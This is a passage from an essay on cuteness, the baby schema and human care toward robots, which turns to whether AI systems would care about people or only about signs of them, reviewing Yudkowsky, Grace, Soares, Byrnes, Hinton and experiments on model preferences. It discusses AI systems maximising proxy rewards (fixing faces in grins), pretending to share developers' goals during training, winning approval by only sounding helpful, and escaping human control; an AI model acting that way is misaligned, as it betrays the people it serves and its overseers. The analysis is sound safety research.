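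Participants rated the cute robot 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the other robot 2.79. They praised the cute robot an average of 2.65 times for each criticism, compared with 1.71 times for the other. If praise counts as +1 and criticism as −1, the average key press scores 0.45 for the cute robot and 0.26 for the other.

The difference in feedback was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.061), even in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.12. Each person also saw a random selection of recordings, so one robot may have performed a little better by chance. Some participants said the plain robot had a "blank stare" or was "unsettling", so they may have been harsh towards an unpleasant face rather than lenient towards a cute one. Testing a third, neutral face would help to separate these two explanations.

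Lenience is also a doubtful form of care. Several participants encouraged both robots, and one said a robot "is trying his best", which sounds like sympathy. But praising a robot for dropping things teaches it to drop them, so if people do go easier on cute robots, their kindness makes those robots less useful to their owners.

As a remedy, Eggers and colleagues propose that the program sometimes turn praise into criticism if a user has often praised poor actions. In a small simulated world, this version learned better than ordinary TAMER when feedback was too positive. However, the program needs a separate score for each action to identify undeserved praise, and TAMER's main attraction is that it can learn without one.

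### Round eyes and trust

Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, tested trust with a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected from inside. They made eight faces by combining large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. Thirty-two people sat in front of the robot and rated how much they trusted each face.

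They also played a game with each robot. The player could give the robot some tokens, which would multiply in value, and the robot would decide how many to return. Players never learned how many it returned, so their choices depended on first impressions. They had a chance to win a £25 voucher, which gave them some reason to take the game seriously.

The table shows the average trust ratings, combined across thick and thin eyebrows.

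| Trust rating (1 to 7) | Round eyes | Narrow eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Large eyes | 4.15 | 3.94 |
| Small eyes | 4.47 | 3.56 |

People trusted faces with round eyes more and gave them more tokens (*p* = 0.001 for both). Eye size had no overall effect on either measure, although Lorenz's list includes large eyes rather than round ones. The most trusted face had small round eyes. In interviews, participants called the large eyes "very intense" or "alien in appearance", so the researchers had probably made them too big. This looks like another peak, but the study tested only two eye sizes, which is too few to locate it.

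Trust also differs from care, since a person who hands over tokens is taking a risk in the hope of a return, not protecting something from harm. The result fits Zebrowitz's account, in which adults with babyish faces seem honest because they look harmless. A company could use the same impression to win customers' trust for a robot that doesn't deserve it.

### Looking after a robot

The clearest signs of protectiveness come from dementia care. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia met robots such as Paro, a furry seal, and battery-powered cats and dogs. Most of the robots had cute features, such as large eyes, rounded faces and oversized heads.

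Some residents treated these robots as if they needed care. One enjoyed feeding a robot cat, and others asked about letting it out or emptying its litter tray. When a baby-like robot called Hiro began to cry, a woman with severe dementia repeatedly tried to undress it, and staff thought she was checking its nappy. Another resident thought Hiro was crying from hunger and said, "I can't breastfeed him."

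These acts come much closer to what Lorenz described than anything people did with drawings or cars, as a comparison of the measures shows.

| What was measured | Object | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Drawn faces and car fronts | Infant features raise ratings, but too much exaggeration can lower them |
| Buying and consuming | Whimsical goods | More indulgence, but not after baby-like cuteness |
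| Leniency | Robot with a cute face | More praise, but the difference may be due to chance |
| Trust | Robot head | More trust with round eyes, but not with large ones |
| Protection | Robots in dementia care | Some residents feed, comfort and worry about them |

But the evidence for protection is also the weakest evidence that infant features are responsible. Wang and colleagues say that the studies don't establish which design cues produced which responses. Hiro cried, and the staff who introduced it treated it like a human baby. A cry or a carer's words could have prompted the same behaviour towards a plain bundle of cloth. Many of the robots were also soft and small enough to hold, which may have reminded residents of pets or children they once looked after. Ohashi and Nittono found that touch barely changes how cute an object looks to an observer, but it may matter more to the person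 holding it.

Dementia is also part of the explanation. Most adults who feel some tenderness towards a toy seal know that it doesn't need feeding, so they don't act on the feeling. A person who can't keep this in mind may act on it. If so, infant features could produce the same impulse in many people but lead to caregiving mainly in those who believe, at least for a moment, that the object is alive.

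### Whether cute robots deceive

Caring for a robot can upset people. In one study that Wang and colleagues review, residents thought a meowing robot cat was asking for something and became distressed when they couldn't provide it. In another, a resident screamed and searched for a robot dog after staff took it away to clean it and change its battery. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that infant features in these robots might be a "dark pattern", a design that steers people's behaviour or limits their conscious choice. The emotional response could override what a resident knows about the robot.

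Whether this is deception depends on the definition. Some philosophers think a robot is deceptive whenever it suggests feelings or mental abilities it lacks, which would cover nearly every robot with a friendly face. Sorell and Draper set a much stricter test, under which a robot is deceptive only if its design leads someone to believe it is a real person or animal. By that standard, a resident who talks to a toy cat may not be deceived.

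It is also hard to tell what residents believe about the robots. One told Paro that he loved it and, while scratching its tummy, said, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." Another felt sorry for a robot cat with "two broken legs" and added that it was a good thing it wasn't real. People without dementia also talk to machines and name them. Affection for a robot is therefore weak evidence that someone has mistaken it for an animal.

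Wang and colleagues propose a test based on two kinds of thinking. People quickly and intuitively take the purring and big eyes as signs of life, but slower thinking can correct that impression. Someone who knows the cat is a machine and plays along has chosen the illusion. The ethical problem arises when the correction doesn't happen, because the person then hasn't agreed to pretend. The distinction is useful but hard to apply, because the same resident may recognise the cat as a machine one day and think it is alive the next. Most of the studies also relied on what carers and researchers observed, so they provide little evidence of what residents themselves believed.

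Supporters of these robots can point to reports of calmer moods, less loneliness and more conversation. A robot can offer some of the comfort of a pet to someone who can no longer look after one, without the risk that an animal goes unfed. Carers already have to decide how honest to be. Wang and colleagues mention a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. If a kind untruth is acceptable there, letting a resident take a purring toy for a cat may be acceptable too.

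Only four of the 26 studies found statistically significant improvements, in alertness, pleasure, communication, and symptoms such as delusions and agitation. Most of the studies just described improvements. These results don't show that a cute face was responsible, because attention from staff or a pleasant new activity could have helped just as much.

That uncertainty weakens the argument for deceiving anyone. If residents benefit from having something soft to hold and talk about, an obviously mechanical robot might help them just as much. Wang and colleagues suggest that visibly mechanical features could be an ethical safeguard, and that staff should introduce the robot as a robot and avoid encouraging false beliefs. They would still allow a deceptive robot if its benefits greatly exceeded the ethical risks, but they leave open who should decide. A trial could give some residents a cute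 robot and others an equally soft but plainly mechanical one, and record their comfort and distress.

Animal-like robots might also direct care towards creatures that need it. Animal charities can't easily bring live pets into lessons on kindness to animals, because the visits stress the animals and children may get bitten. Voysey, Baillie and colleagues (2025), in *Co-designing Zoomorphic Robot Concepts for Animal Welfare Education*, asked 11 educators and 24 children aged 8 to 11 to design a robot pet for these lessons. The participants favoured natural-looking fur, a face and tail that show how the animal feels, and a negative reaction when a child mistreats it. Such a robot would teach children to notice what an animal needs, which they can't learn from large eyes and round cheeks. The workshops produced designs rather than a finished robot, so nobody yet knows whether children who practise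 on one would treat real pets better.

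## Whether an AI would care about people or about signs of humanness

Adults can feel tender towards a toy seal that needs nothing from them. An AI system trained to care about people could misfire in a similar way if it had instead learned to respond to smiles, faces or friendly speech. It might try to produce more smiles whether or not anyone was happy, and neglect people who can't smile.

Researchers disagree about how likely an AI is to care about signs of humanness instead of people. Pessimists argue that a machine can't learn from examples alone which of their features matters, and that a powerful machine that cared about the wrong feature would find ways to produce it without the person. Optimists reply that computers already learn complicated human concepts from examples, usually without leaving out anything important. Both sides have argued mostly about faces.

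### Machines that learn from smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that the basic emotion of intelligent machines should be "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more powerful machines, in which signs of happiness would reinforce the behaviour that preceded them and signs of unhappiness would discourage it.

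Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to study the risks of advanced AI, objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine that intelligent would read human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures of smiles wouldn't fool it. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that the training examples would fit smiles just as well as happiness.

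He illustrates the problem with a story about the US Army, though he has never managed to trace it and it may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but when the Pentagon tried it on different photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather. Their test couldn't reveal this, because the weather differed in the same way in the extra photographs.

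Smiles could accompany happiness in a training set as reliably as clouds accompanied tanks. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that learns from pictures of smiles, labelled positive, and pictures of frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. Both "a smile on a person's face" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit all the labels. The machine has never seen a molecular smiley face, which would fit only the second description, so nothing in its training shows which one the engineers meant.

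More examples reduce the ambiguity but can't remove it. An image of four pixels, each black or white, can take 2⁴ = 16 forms. A concept is a way of sorting all 16 into "yes" and "no", so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. Each new labelled image rules out half of those that remain. After ten images, 2⁶ = 64 concepts still fit all ten labels, and they differ on the other six images. Yudkowsky's example uses black-and-white pictures 256 pixels wide and 256 high, and the number of possible pictures alone has almost 20,000 digits.

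A learning system therefore needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the examples equally well. Children need one too. A child who has met a few dogs could take "dog" to mean anything with four legs, or any animal seen in the morning, but soon settles on roughly what adults mean. So the counting argument shows that examples alone don't determine what a machine learns, but not that the machine will learn the wrong concept.

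### Telling things apart and valuing one of them

Hibbard's reply about accurate recognition addresses only part of the problem. Yudkowsky agrees that telling a smiley face from a happy person is trivial, since a computer can check that the two pictures have different pixels. But the machine also has to decide whether the smiley face counts as an example of what it should produce, and the pixels don't determine that. The answer depends on the goal. Somebody sorting paintings would count the Mona Lisa as smiling, but somebody who wants to make people happy would leave her out because she is only paint.

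In a later comment, Yudkowsky pointed out that the smile of a person with severe burns also looks different from an ordinary smile. A machine could detect that both this person and the smiley face are unusual and still be unable to determine which to include. If it excluded everything unusual, it would correctly reject the smiley face but also reject the burned person, who would get no help.

Adults show this gap between recognition and response when they find a doll cute despite knowing it isn't a baby. But few of them try to feed it, and Hibbard could say that an intelligent machine would likewise act on what it knew.

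But adults have other reasons not to feed a doll. They want real children to be well, and they don't want to waste food. A machine rewarded only for smiles would have no such reasons. Yudkowsky argued that Hibbard's plan would be even worse if the machine could perfectly distinguish smiles from happiness, because the machine would still pursue the smiles.

The smiley-face example is a little unfair to Hibbard, who wanted the machine to learn happiness from voices and body language as well as faces. Combining these cues would rule out crude lookalikes such as smiley faces, which have no voice, but not a convincing film of a happy person. In 2004 Hibbard added another check, in which people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce things that resembled a programmer saying "yes".

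He also thought that good behaviour early on would be misleading. While a machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it looks as if it cares about them. Once it is powerful enough, the same goal could lead it to surgically fix people's faces in a grin, because that would produce more smiles.

Some cases are hard because people haven't yet decided what they think. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support became the subject of a long legal battle. A machine couldn't learn from pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks whether switching off life support is murder, because no ancient Greek was ever on life support. But the people who argued over Schiavo didn't agree either, so a machine that had learned the human concept perfectly would also be unsure, and should ask.

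### Why learned faces have noses

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values are fragile, meaning that losing just one could ruin the future. Without boredom, for instance, a powerful AI might repeat a single perfect moment for ever. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps in the argument that AI could destroy humanity, Katja Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face.

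Computers that learn to draw faces don't leave out the nose. Grace looked at a website of computer-generated portraits and found that almost none had obvious errors. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, and Grace thinks people make a similar mistake when they leave out boredom while trying to write down human values from memory. A system that learns from a lot of data makes smaller errors, spread over many features.

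Grace therefore asks how large the gap between an AI's values and human values would be, and how large a gap people could live with. People already disagree about values, partly because they learned from different examples, and most don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. More training data should also narrow the gap. But she acknowledges that if an AI understood it was in training and only pretended to share its developers' goals, its real goals could be almost anything.

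Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was unimpressed by the portraits. He said he would pay attention when the image a model scores as most face-like looked human. He accepted that an AI can work out what a face is, but he worried about an AI that tries to make something as face-like as possible.

Commenters objected that nobody uses face generators in that way. They were right about generators, but Soares was thinking of a different procedure.

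### Generating and maximising

A face generator is a neural network, trained on photographs, that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a face. Different lists give different faces. A well-trained generator produces common kinds of face often and rare kinds rarely, and no step in the process searches for the best face. One commenter noted that setting all the random numbers to zero, the middle of their range, produces a normal portrait.

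Maximising uses a detector, a network that scores how much any picture looks like a face. A program changes each pixel of a picture slightly in whichever direction raises the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The detector was trained to separate faces from the other pictures in its training set, so its scores are unreliable for pictures unlike any of those. The program moves the picture towards whatever kind has the most inflated score, and often ends with a strange pattern that scores higher than any photograph. That pattern is a supernormal stimulus for the detector, much as Tinbergen's striped rod was for gull chicks.

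Many image generators mix the two methods. In an invented example, a generator draws a strange pattern one time in a million and an ordinary face the rest of the time. A detector scores the ordinary face at 0.95 and the pattern at 0.999. The mixed method multiplies each picture's normal frequency by its score raised to the power *w*, so a larger *w* gives the detector more influence.

| Influence of the detector (*w*) | How often the strange pattern appears |
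|---|---|
| 0 (generating only) | 1 time in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | About 1 time in 6,500 |
| 275 | About half the time |
| 400 | More than 99% of the time |

The detector is the same in every row and is only slightly wrong about the pattern. This error hardly matters when the score is optimized lightly, but it determines the result once the score is optimized strongly enough.

So the dispute is about which procedure a powerful AI would resemble. Soares's defenders said that typical essays are mediocre, so anyone who wants a brilliant one needs a reliable sense of what makes an essay brilliant. An AI that is supposed to do better than people ever have must also consider atypical plans, and its idea of a good outcome may be least reliable for those plans.

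A critic answered that sensible agents don't try to set off their own detectors. People want good friends, but they don't search for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense that someone is friendly. Tinbergen's gull chicks fit this reply, since they pecked at the striped rod when he offered it but never went looking for one.

Tinbergen, not the animals he studied, searched for the exaggerated features that triggered their instincts, and toy makers and dog breeders do the same for people. Similarly, even if an AI never tried to maximise its own feeling of concern, users or other AI systems could exploit it by trying different cues until they found what triggered that concern.

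### What has changed since these exchanges

Learning from examples has worked far better than Yudkowsky suggested it would in 2008. He mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became extremely strong at chess by training a network on games it had played against itself, although it also searched ahead through possible moves. Hibbard was right that machines would learn to distinguish a happy person from a microscopic smiley face, and any leading chatbot can now explain the difference.

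In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky describes the real problem as one of communication, because no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". Machines now grasp such categories much better than that passage suggested, and they do so while people can still change how they behave. Some of Yudkowsky's supporters say he never doubted that machines could understand these categories, and that the difficulty was always to make them care about what they understood. Many of them have argued this since, but it isn't the problem the passage describes. His separate point, that recognising something differs from valuing it, doesn't depend on how well machines learn.

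The comparison with face generators also fits less well than it did in 2022. Developers still begin by training a language model to predict text, which makes it a generator. They then use reinforcement learning to raise a score, which may come from a prediction of what people will approve of or from an automatic check that the model completed a task. Developers often penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which works much like keeping *w* low in the table. But as they train models to pursue goals over long tasks, more of the models' behaviour comes from training to raise a score. Today's systems fall between Grace's portraits and the maximiser Soares had in mind.

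### Whether a little care would be enough

An AI could learn a muddled mix of concern for people and attraction to signs of them. If it were powerful enough, even slight concern for people might seem sufficient. Suppose it had a million equally strong preferences, including one for free people to get what they want. A millionth of the resources within its reach could still give everyone a comfortable life.

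Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference from every idea it meets, and think that tendency may be a human quirk. Even if an AI did, its preferences would affect one another. Many people want to preserve nature, but would probably get rid of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that eat animals alive if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly keep an altered version that better suited its other preferences.

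Flat-faced dogs are a milder example from our own history. Their owners' sincere affection helps sustain the harmful breeding. But some people who care about dogs now campaign against it, so concern for the animals can also correct the harm caused by liking their looks.

An AI's concern for people could also take many forms. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants every wish, including the first one someone makes for humanity's destruction. Another AI might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, even if people came to regret them. A third might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

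They call these illustrations, not predictions. The list has the same weakness as the counting argument about images. There are many bad ways to interpret "free people getting what they want", but their number doesn't show how likely an AI is to choose one. Human writing contains a great deal about people who regret their wishes and hardly anything in favour of a paradise for worms, so Grace would expect an AI trained on it to learn something fairly close to the ordinary meaning.

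Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that engineers wouldn't have to list every human value and give each the right weight. In principle, an AI could have a goal that points at humanity and at whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if wiser and better informed. They believe that humanity could one day build such a system, but not with today's coarse training methods or while companies are racing each other. They also consider it more important that an AI let people correct it after they discover a mistake.

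Grace and *If Anyone Builds It* agree that a machine could care about people themselves. They disagree about whether current methods come close to producing that concern, and about how much damage a close but imperfect version would do.

### Crude detectors that teach richer concepts

Humans sometimes care about people themselves, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to work out how the brain produces this care. He posted his main account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in 2024 and published a preprint version in 2026.

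Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the learning system resembles a neural network that starts with random settings and improves with experience. The steering system is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape what the other system learns.

The steering system can't contain a concept as rich as "person", because people build such concepts during their lives. Byrnes thinks it contains crude detectors instead, which respond to simple patterns in faces, voices and ways of walking. He compares them to an inborn detector for dangerous spiders, which would also fire at a centipede and might miss a venomous spider that looked odd and kept still.

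A crude detector can still help a person learn a better concept. Whenever it fires, the learning system adjusts a predictor to link the reaction to whatever the person is thinking about. The detector also draws the person's attention to what set it off, so somebody who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears learns to react to spiders and not to Taylor Swift. Eventually the thought of a spider alone can cause the reaction.

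Without this step, people could get rid of their fear by closing their eyes. The same step lets someone worry about a friend in another country when no face or voice is setting off a detector. This is the most hopeful part of Byrnes's account, because concern that began with surface cues can extend to a person who shows none of them.

The learned concern can still go wrong. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes sympathy for a teddy bear as a false positive, along with the attempt by Google engineer Blake Lemoine to help the company's chatbot LaMDA, which he believed was sentient. Indifference to the suffering of slaves is a false negative. Such indifference can arise because people pay no attention to the victims, see them as enemies or as unimportant, wrongly assume they are doing well, or don't really see them as people. For example, someone who focuses on another person's deformities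 instead of their face may feel less sympathy.

Some false negatives are motivated. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and people can relieve that feeling by helping, but also by looking away or deciding that the friend is fine. Lorenz's theory doesn't include such a motive, because in it infant-like features trigger care automatically, as a key opens a lock. An AI that lost reward whenever it noticed suffering could similarly avoid the loss by not noticing.

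Byrnes studies human sympathy partly because he hopes to build something like it into future AI. Like Hibbard's, his plan would use software that recognises people to help supply the AI's reward, and modern software could recognise them far more accurately than the brain's crude detectors do. But he thinks sympathy alone is a poor guide even when it has the right target, because it gives people some reason to put an unhappy person into a machine that produces pleasant experiences, with or without that person's consent. He thinks people mostly resist this because they also want others' approval.

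Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, but calls the particular circuits for compassion speculative. If he is right, both sides of the long argument over whether the response to babies is inborn or learned may be partly correct. A rough inborn response to a few features could train a much broader one, which would then vary with experience.

### Hinton's maternal machines

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has made a proposal that sounds even closer to Lorenz. He called on developers to give AI "maternal instincts" at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects AI to become more intelligent than people and to seek more control, so he thinks that trying to keep it submissive will fail. The only case he can think of in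 which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. In his analogy, AI will be the mother and people will be the babies (Fortune, 2025).

Hinton admitted that the technical details were unclear. TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"* also reports a reply from Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, who called this the wrong way to frame the problem. Li wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection has force, because mothers routinely overrule small children, often rightly. But her alternative assumes that people will stay in charge, which Hinton doubts.

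Research suggests that a baby controls its mother largely through cues such as crying and smiling. Anything else that produces those cues can gain some of the same control, as the crying robot Hiro did. A machine that responded to people as mothers respond to babies could be misled in the same way.

Maternal care is also selective, whereas Hinton needs a machine that cares about billions of adults, who are unrelated to it and look nothing like infants. He is presumably using motherhood as an example of lasting concern for someone weaker, not as an instinct for engineers to copy in detail. If so, the comparison describes the result he wants but not how engineers could produce it.

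Hinton has repeated the proposal many times, including to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reports that when he was asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really". The paper starts with childhood, arguing that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. Good parents give their children something that lasts after the parents are gone, so the paper examines how a neural network could learn care and keep it.

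At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton again urged developers to build concern for people into AI, but he too questioned whether it would last, since AI systems may be able to rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Human mothers can't edit their own instincts, so motherhood offers no evidence about whether care would survive such changes.

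### What the comparison with cuteness adds

Most of these arguments rely on imagined machines, but the response to infant features is a real example. A process that favoured care for infants also produced tenderness towards things that resemble them. If people learn much of this response, as Kawaguchi and Waller think possible, the comparison with a trained AI is closer.

Human care mostly reaches those who need it, even with the baby schema's influence. Parents look after babies who have few of the expected features, and people give money to strangers they will never see. An optimist can therefore cite the baby schema to argue that care can be sensitive to surface cues and still reach the right recipients.

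However, no one knows how often human care misfires. Researchers have measured how cute people find a picture or how willing they say they are to help, but not how many acts of care go to lookalikes or how many people miss out on care because they lack the usual cues. Such a count would also depend heavily on how many lookalikes there are, as in the invented example of babies and dolls. The human case therefore gives no figure to apply to an AI.

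Genes can specify only a few rough features to respond to, and natural selection could act only on situations that our ancestors met. An AI model's training data, by contrast, contains many examples of dolls, mannequins, forced smiles and people who can't speak, usually with text that explains how the appearance differs from the reality. That should help the model distinguish people from the usual signs of a person, at least in cases that people have already written about.

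In another respect, natural selection was stricter than AI training often is. It favoured adults whose children actually survived, so a parent gained nothing by only seeming to care. Developers often train AI on the approval of people who see a model's answer but not what happens afterwards, so a model can get that approval either by helping someone or by sounding as though it has.

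## What today's AI models respond to when they judge people

Experiments on existing models can replace some of this argument with evidence, provided it is clear what they measured. A model shows *recognition* if it can tell a person from a lookalike or predict which faces people will like. It shows *preference* if it favours one individual over another when made to choose. It shows *concern* only if it gives something up to help someone, such as time or progress on its task. Researchers have mostly measured recognition and preference, which are easier to test. Most of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

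### Humans, dogs and chimpanzees

A written dilemma has no faces or voices, so the main cue that someone is human is the word "human". Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested how much that word matters. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, dilemmas in which there was time to save only one of two sinking boats, one holding humans and the other dogs or pigs. The models nearly always saved a single human rather than 100 animals, a stronger preference for humans than adults or children had shown in an earlier study of the same dilemmas.

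The models might have favoured humans for being human, or for the mental abilities that humans usually have. Another set of dilemmas helps to separate these explanations. In each, two individuals were dying of the same disease, and there was only enough medicine for one. Each individual had either high or low mental capacity, but both had the same capacity to suffer.

| Who needs the medicine | What people chose | What the seven models chose |
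|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee with equal capacity | The human | No preference, in all seven |
| Human with higher capacity than the chimpanzee | The human | The human in six, no preference in one |
| Chimpanzee with higher capacity than the human | The human | The chimpanzee in five, no preference in two |
| Two humans with different capacities | A slight preference for higher capacity | A strong preference for higher capacity in nearly all |

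In one experiment, the word "human" no longer made any difference to the models when the text said that a human and a chimpanzee had the same abilities. This is the best evidence that models can respond to more than a label. The experiment measured preference, since the models gave up nothing to save anyone.

However, the text drew attention to mental capacity and gave the models little other information. Jotautaitė and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models would have given as much weight to an obviously irrelevant attribute if the text had stressed that instead. They also assume that the questionnaires were in the models' training data, so some answers may reflect what the models had read about these dilemmas.

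Mental capacity is also a poor guide to who is a person. Newborn babies and some people with severe disabilities have less of it than most adults. An AI that allocated medicine as most of these models did would put such people last, although they may depend on help the most. If the AI's concern is supposed to cover every person, that would be a false negative, even though the AI had not judged them by appearance.

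The models relied on more familiar distinctions when the text didn't mention mental capacity. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. For pigs, cows and chickens, the models wrote neutral or approving continuations 59 per cent of the time on average. For cats, dogs and dolphins, they refused about 95 per cent of the time. Mental capacity seems unlikely to explain such a large gap between pigs and dogs, so the models were probably following Western customs about which animals people eat.

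In a third experiment, 17 models judged 1,003 statements that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. On average, they recognised 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but called only 34 per cent morally wrong. Many people would give similar answers, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but it does show that real models can recognise a category, here speciesism, without objecting to it.

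The same data give a weak hint that cuteness may affect the models' judgements. Models condemned 69 per cent of the statements about rabbits but 27 per cent of those about sheep. The kind of use doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because even fur, the most condemned use, averaged only 49 per cent. But rabbits are also common pets, and nobody measured how cutely the models or their training data portrayed each species.

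### The same dilemma in words and pictures

If human faces and bodies attracted a model's concern, it should favour humans more when it can see them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, found the opposite. They gave six vision-language models the same moral dilemmas in three forms:

- **Text:** a short written description.
- **Image:** a picture of the scene that also contained the written description.
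- **Caption:** the model described the picture and copied out its text, then made its choice from those words alone.

The caption version helps separate the effect of extra detail from the effect of seeing the picture. If captions and images lead to different choices, the detail alone can't explain the difference.

When given text, the models preferred to save humans over animals, the young over the old, and civilians over criminals. Yang and colleagues put the strength of the preference for humans at about 0.9 in one passage and below 0.5 in another, so its exact size is uncertain. These preferences weakened somewhat with captions and fell almost to zero with images, including the preference for humans.

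The number of lives at stake also mattered less with images than with text. With text, the chance that LLaMA-3.2-90B would act rose from 10 per cent when acting would take ten lives and save one to 60 per cent when it would take one and save ten. With images, the chance stayed between 30 and 35 per cent whatever the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B acted about 10 per cent of the time with text and nearly always with images.

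The dilemma was the same each time, so these results count against the idea that the models had a stable preference for saving people. Seeing humans made the models favour them less, so the results don't show an attraction to human appearance either. The models may have been worse at using information from a picture. They could copy out the text in the images almost perfectly, but a model can copy a sentence without taking it into account. The larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed the number of lives fairly consistently in all three forms, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

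One result seems to contradict this, but it may only reflect a drop in other influences. In a trolley problem that varied the characters' race, gender and profession, these traits accounted for 58 per cent of the influences on Qwen3-VL-8B's choices with captions and 95 per cent with images. If the traits had an influence of 58 units in both versions, while everything else fell from 42 units to 3, their share would rise to 58 / 61, or 95 per cent, without any change in their own influence.

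The pictures also looked like scenes from a simple video game. Blocky figures have few of the cues of a real face, so photographs might affect the models differently. As with the boats, the study measured preferences in imaginary cases.

### Attractive faces

Studies with photographs give clearer evidence that appearance matters. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 to rate the attractiveness of 102 faces from 1 to 7, and compared their answers with existing ratings from 2,513 people.

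The models rated the faces much higher than people did, with averages between 4.4 and 5.2 compared with 3.0, but ranked them in much the same order. Three of the models had rank correlations of about 0.75 with the average human rating, and Grok's was 0.58. A typical person's correlation with everyone else's average was 0.59, so most of the models predicted the average human rating better than a typical person would.

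The models recognized which faces people admire, but a model can do this without treating anyone differently because of it. The high ratings may reflect politeness learned in training. Grandas and colleagues work for a company that sells beauty advice, though they published their analysis plan before collecting the models' ratings.

Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, tested whether a person's looks affect a model's other judgements of them. They showed seven open models (4 to 13 billion parameters) photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter. For each photograph, the model had to choose between two descriptions, such as "confident" and "insecure". The researchers varied the order of the options and asked every question with three random seeds, collecting about seven million answers.

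Averaged across the models, the filter significantly changed the answers to 92.6 per cent of the 33 questions that offered a choice between a good and a bad trait. (The paper's abstract gives 94.8 per cent.) In nearly all these cases, the filtered face got the good trait more often. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect.

That percentage measures how consistent the effect was, not how large. With 462 photographs in each group, a test at this level of significance would usually detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so some of the effects could be small. The models also couldn't answer that a photograph can't show whether someone is insecure, so a slight leaning that would never appear in an ordinary conversation could decide a forced choice.

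Beauty filters usually alter several features at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues changed one feature at a time in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024). They used 18,000 computer-generated faces and CLIP, an older model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. For each face, they compared the score for phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person" with the score for a neutral phrase.

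Making the same face smile changed these scores more than changing its age did, and changing the lighting had about as much effect as changing the age. A smile is reasonable evidence that someone is being friendly, so CLIP's response to it wasn't necessarily a mistake. Lighting isn't evidence of a person's character, and changing it seemed to strengthen or weaken CLIP's match with good and bad descriptions alike, as if some faces were easier to read.

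The studies by Gulati and Hausladen measured what models associate with a face. Those associations could lead to unequal treatment if a model had to decide whom to believe or hire, but neither study gave a model the chance to help anyone. An AI might rate a person as less trustworthy and still call an ambulance for them just as quickly.

### A taste for machine-written text

An AI can't see the face of someone who deals with it only in writing, but the person's style can serve as a cue. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer things that another model has described. For each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, they had a description by a human and others by five language models. The same five models then chose between a human description and a machine-written one.

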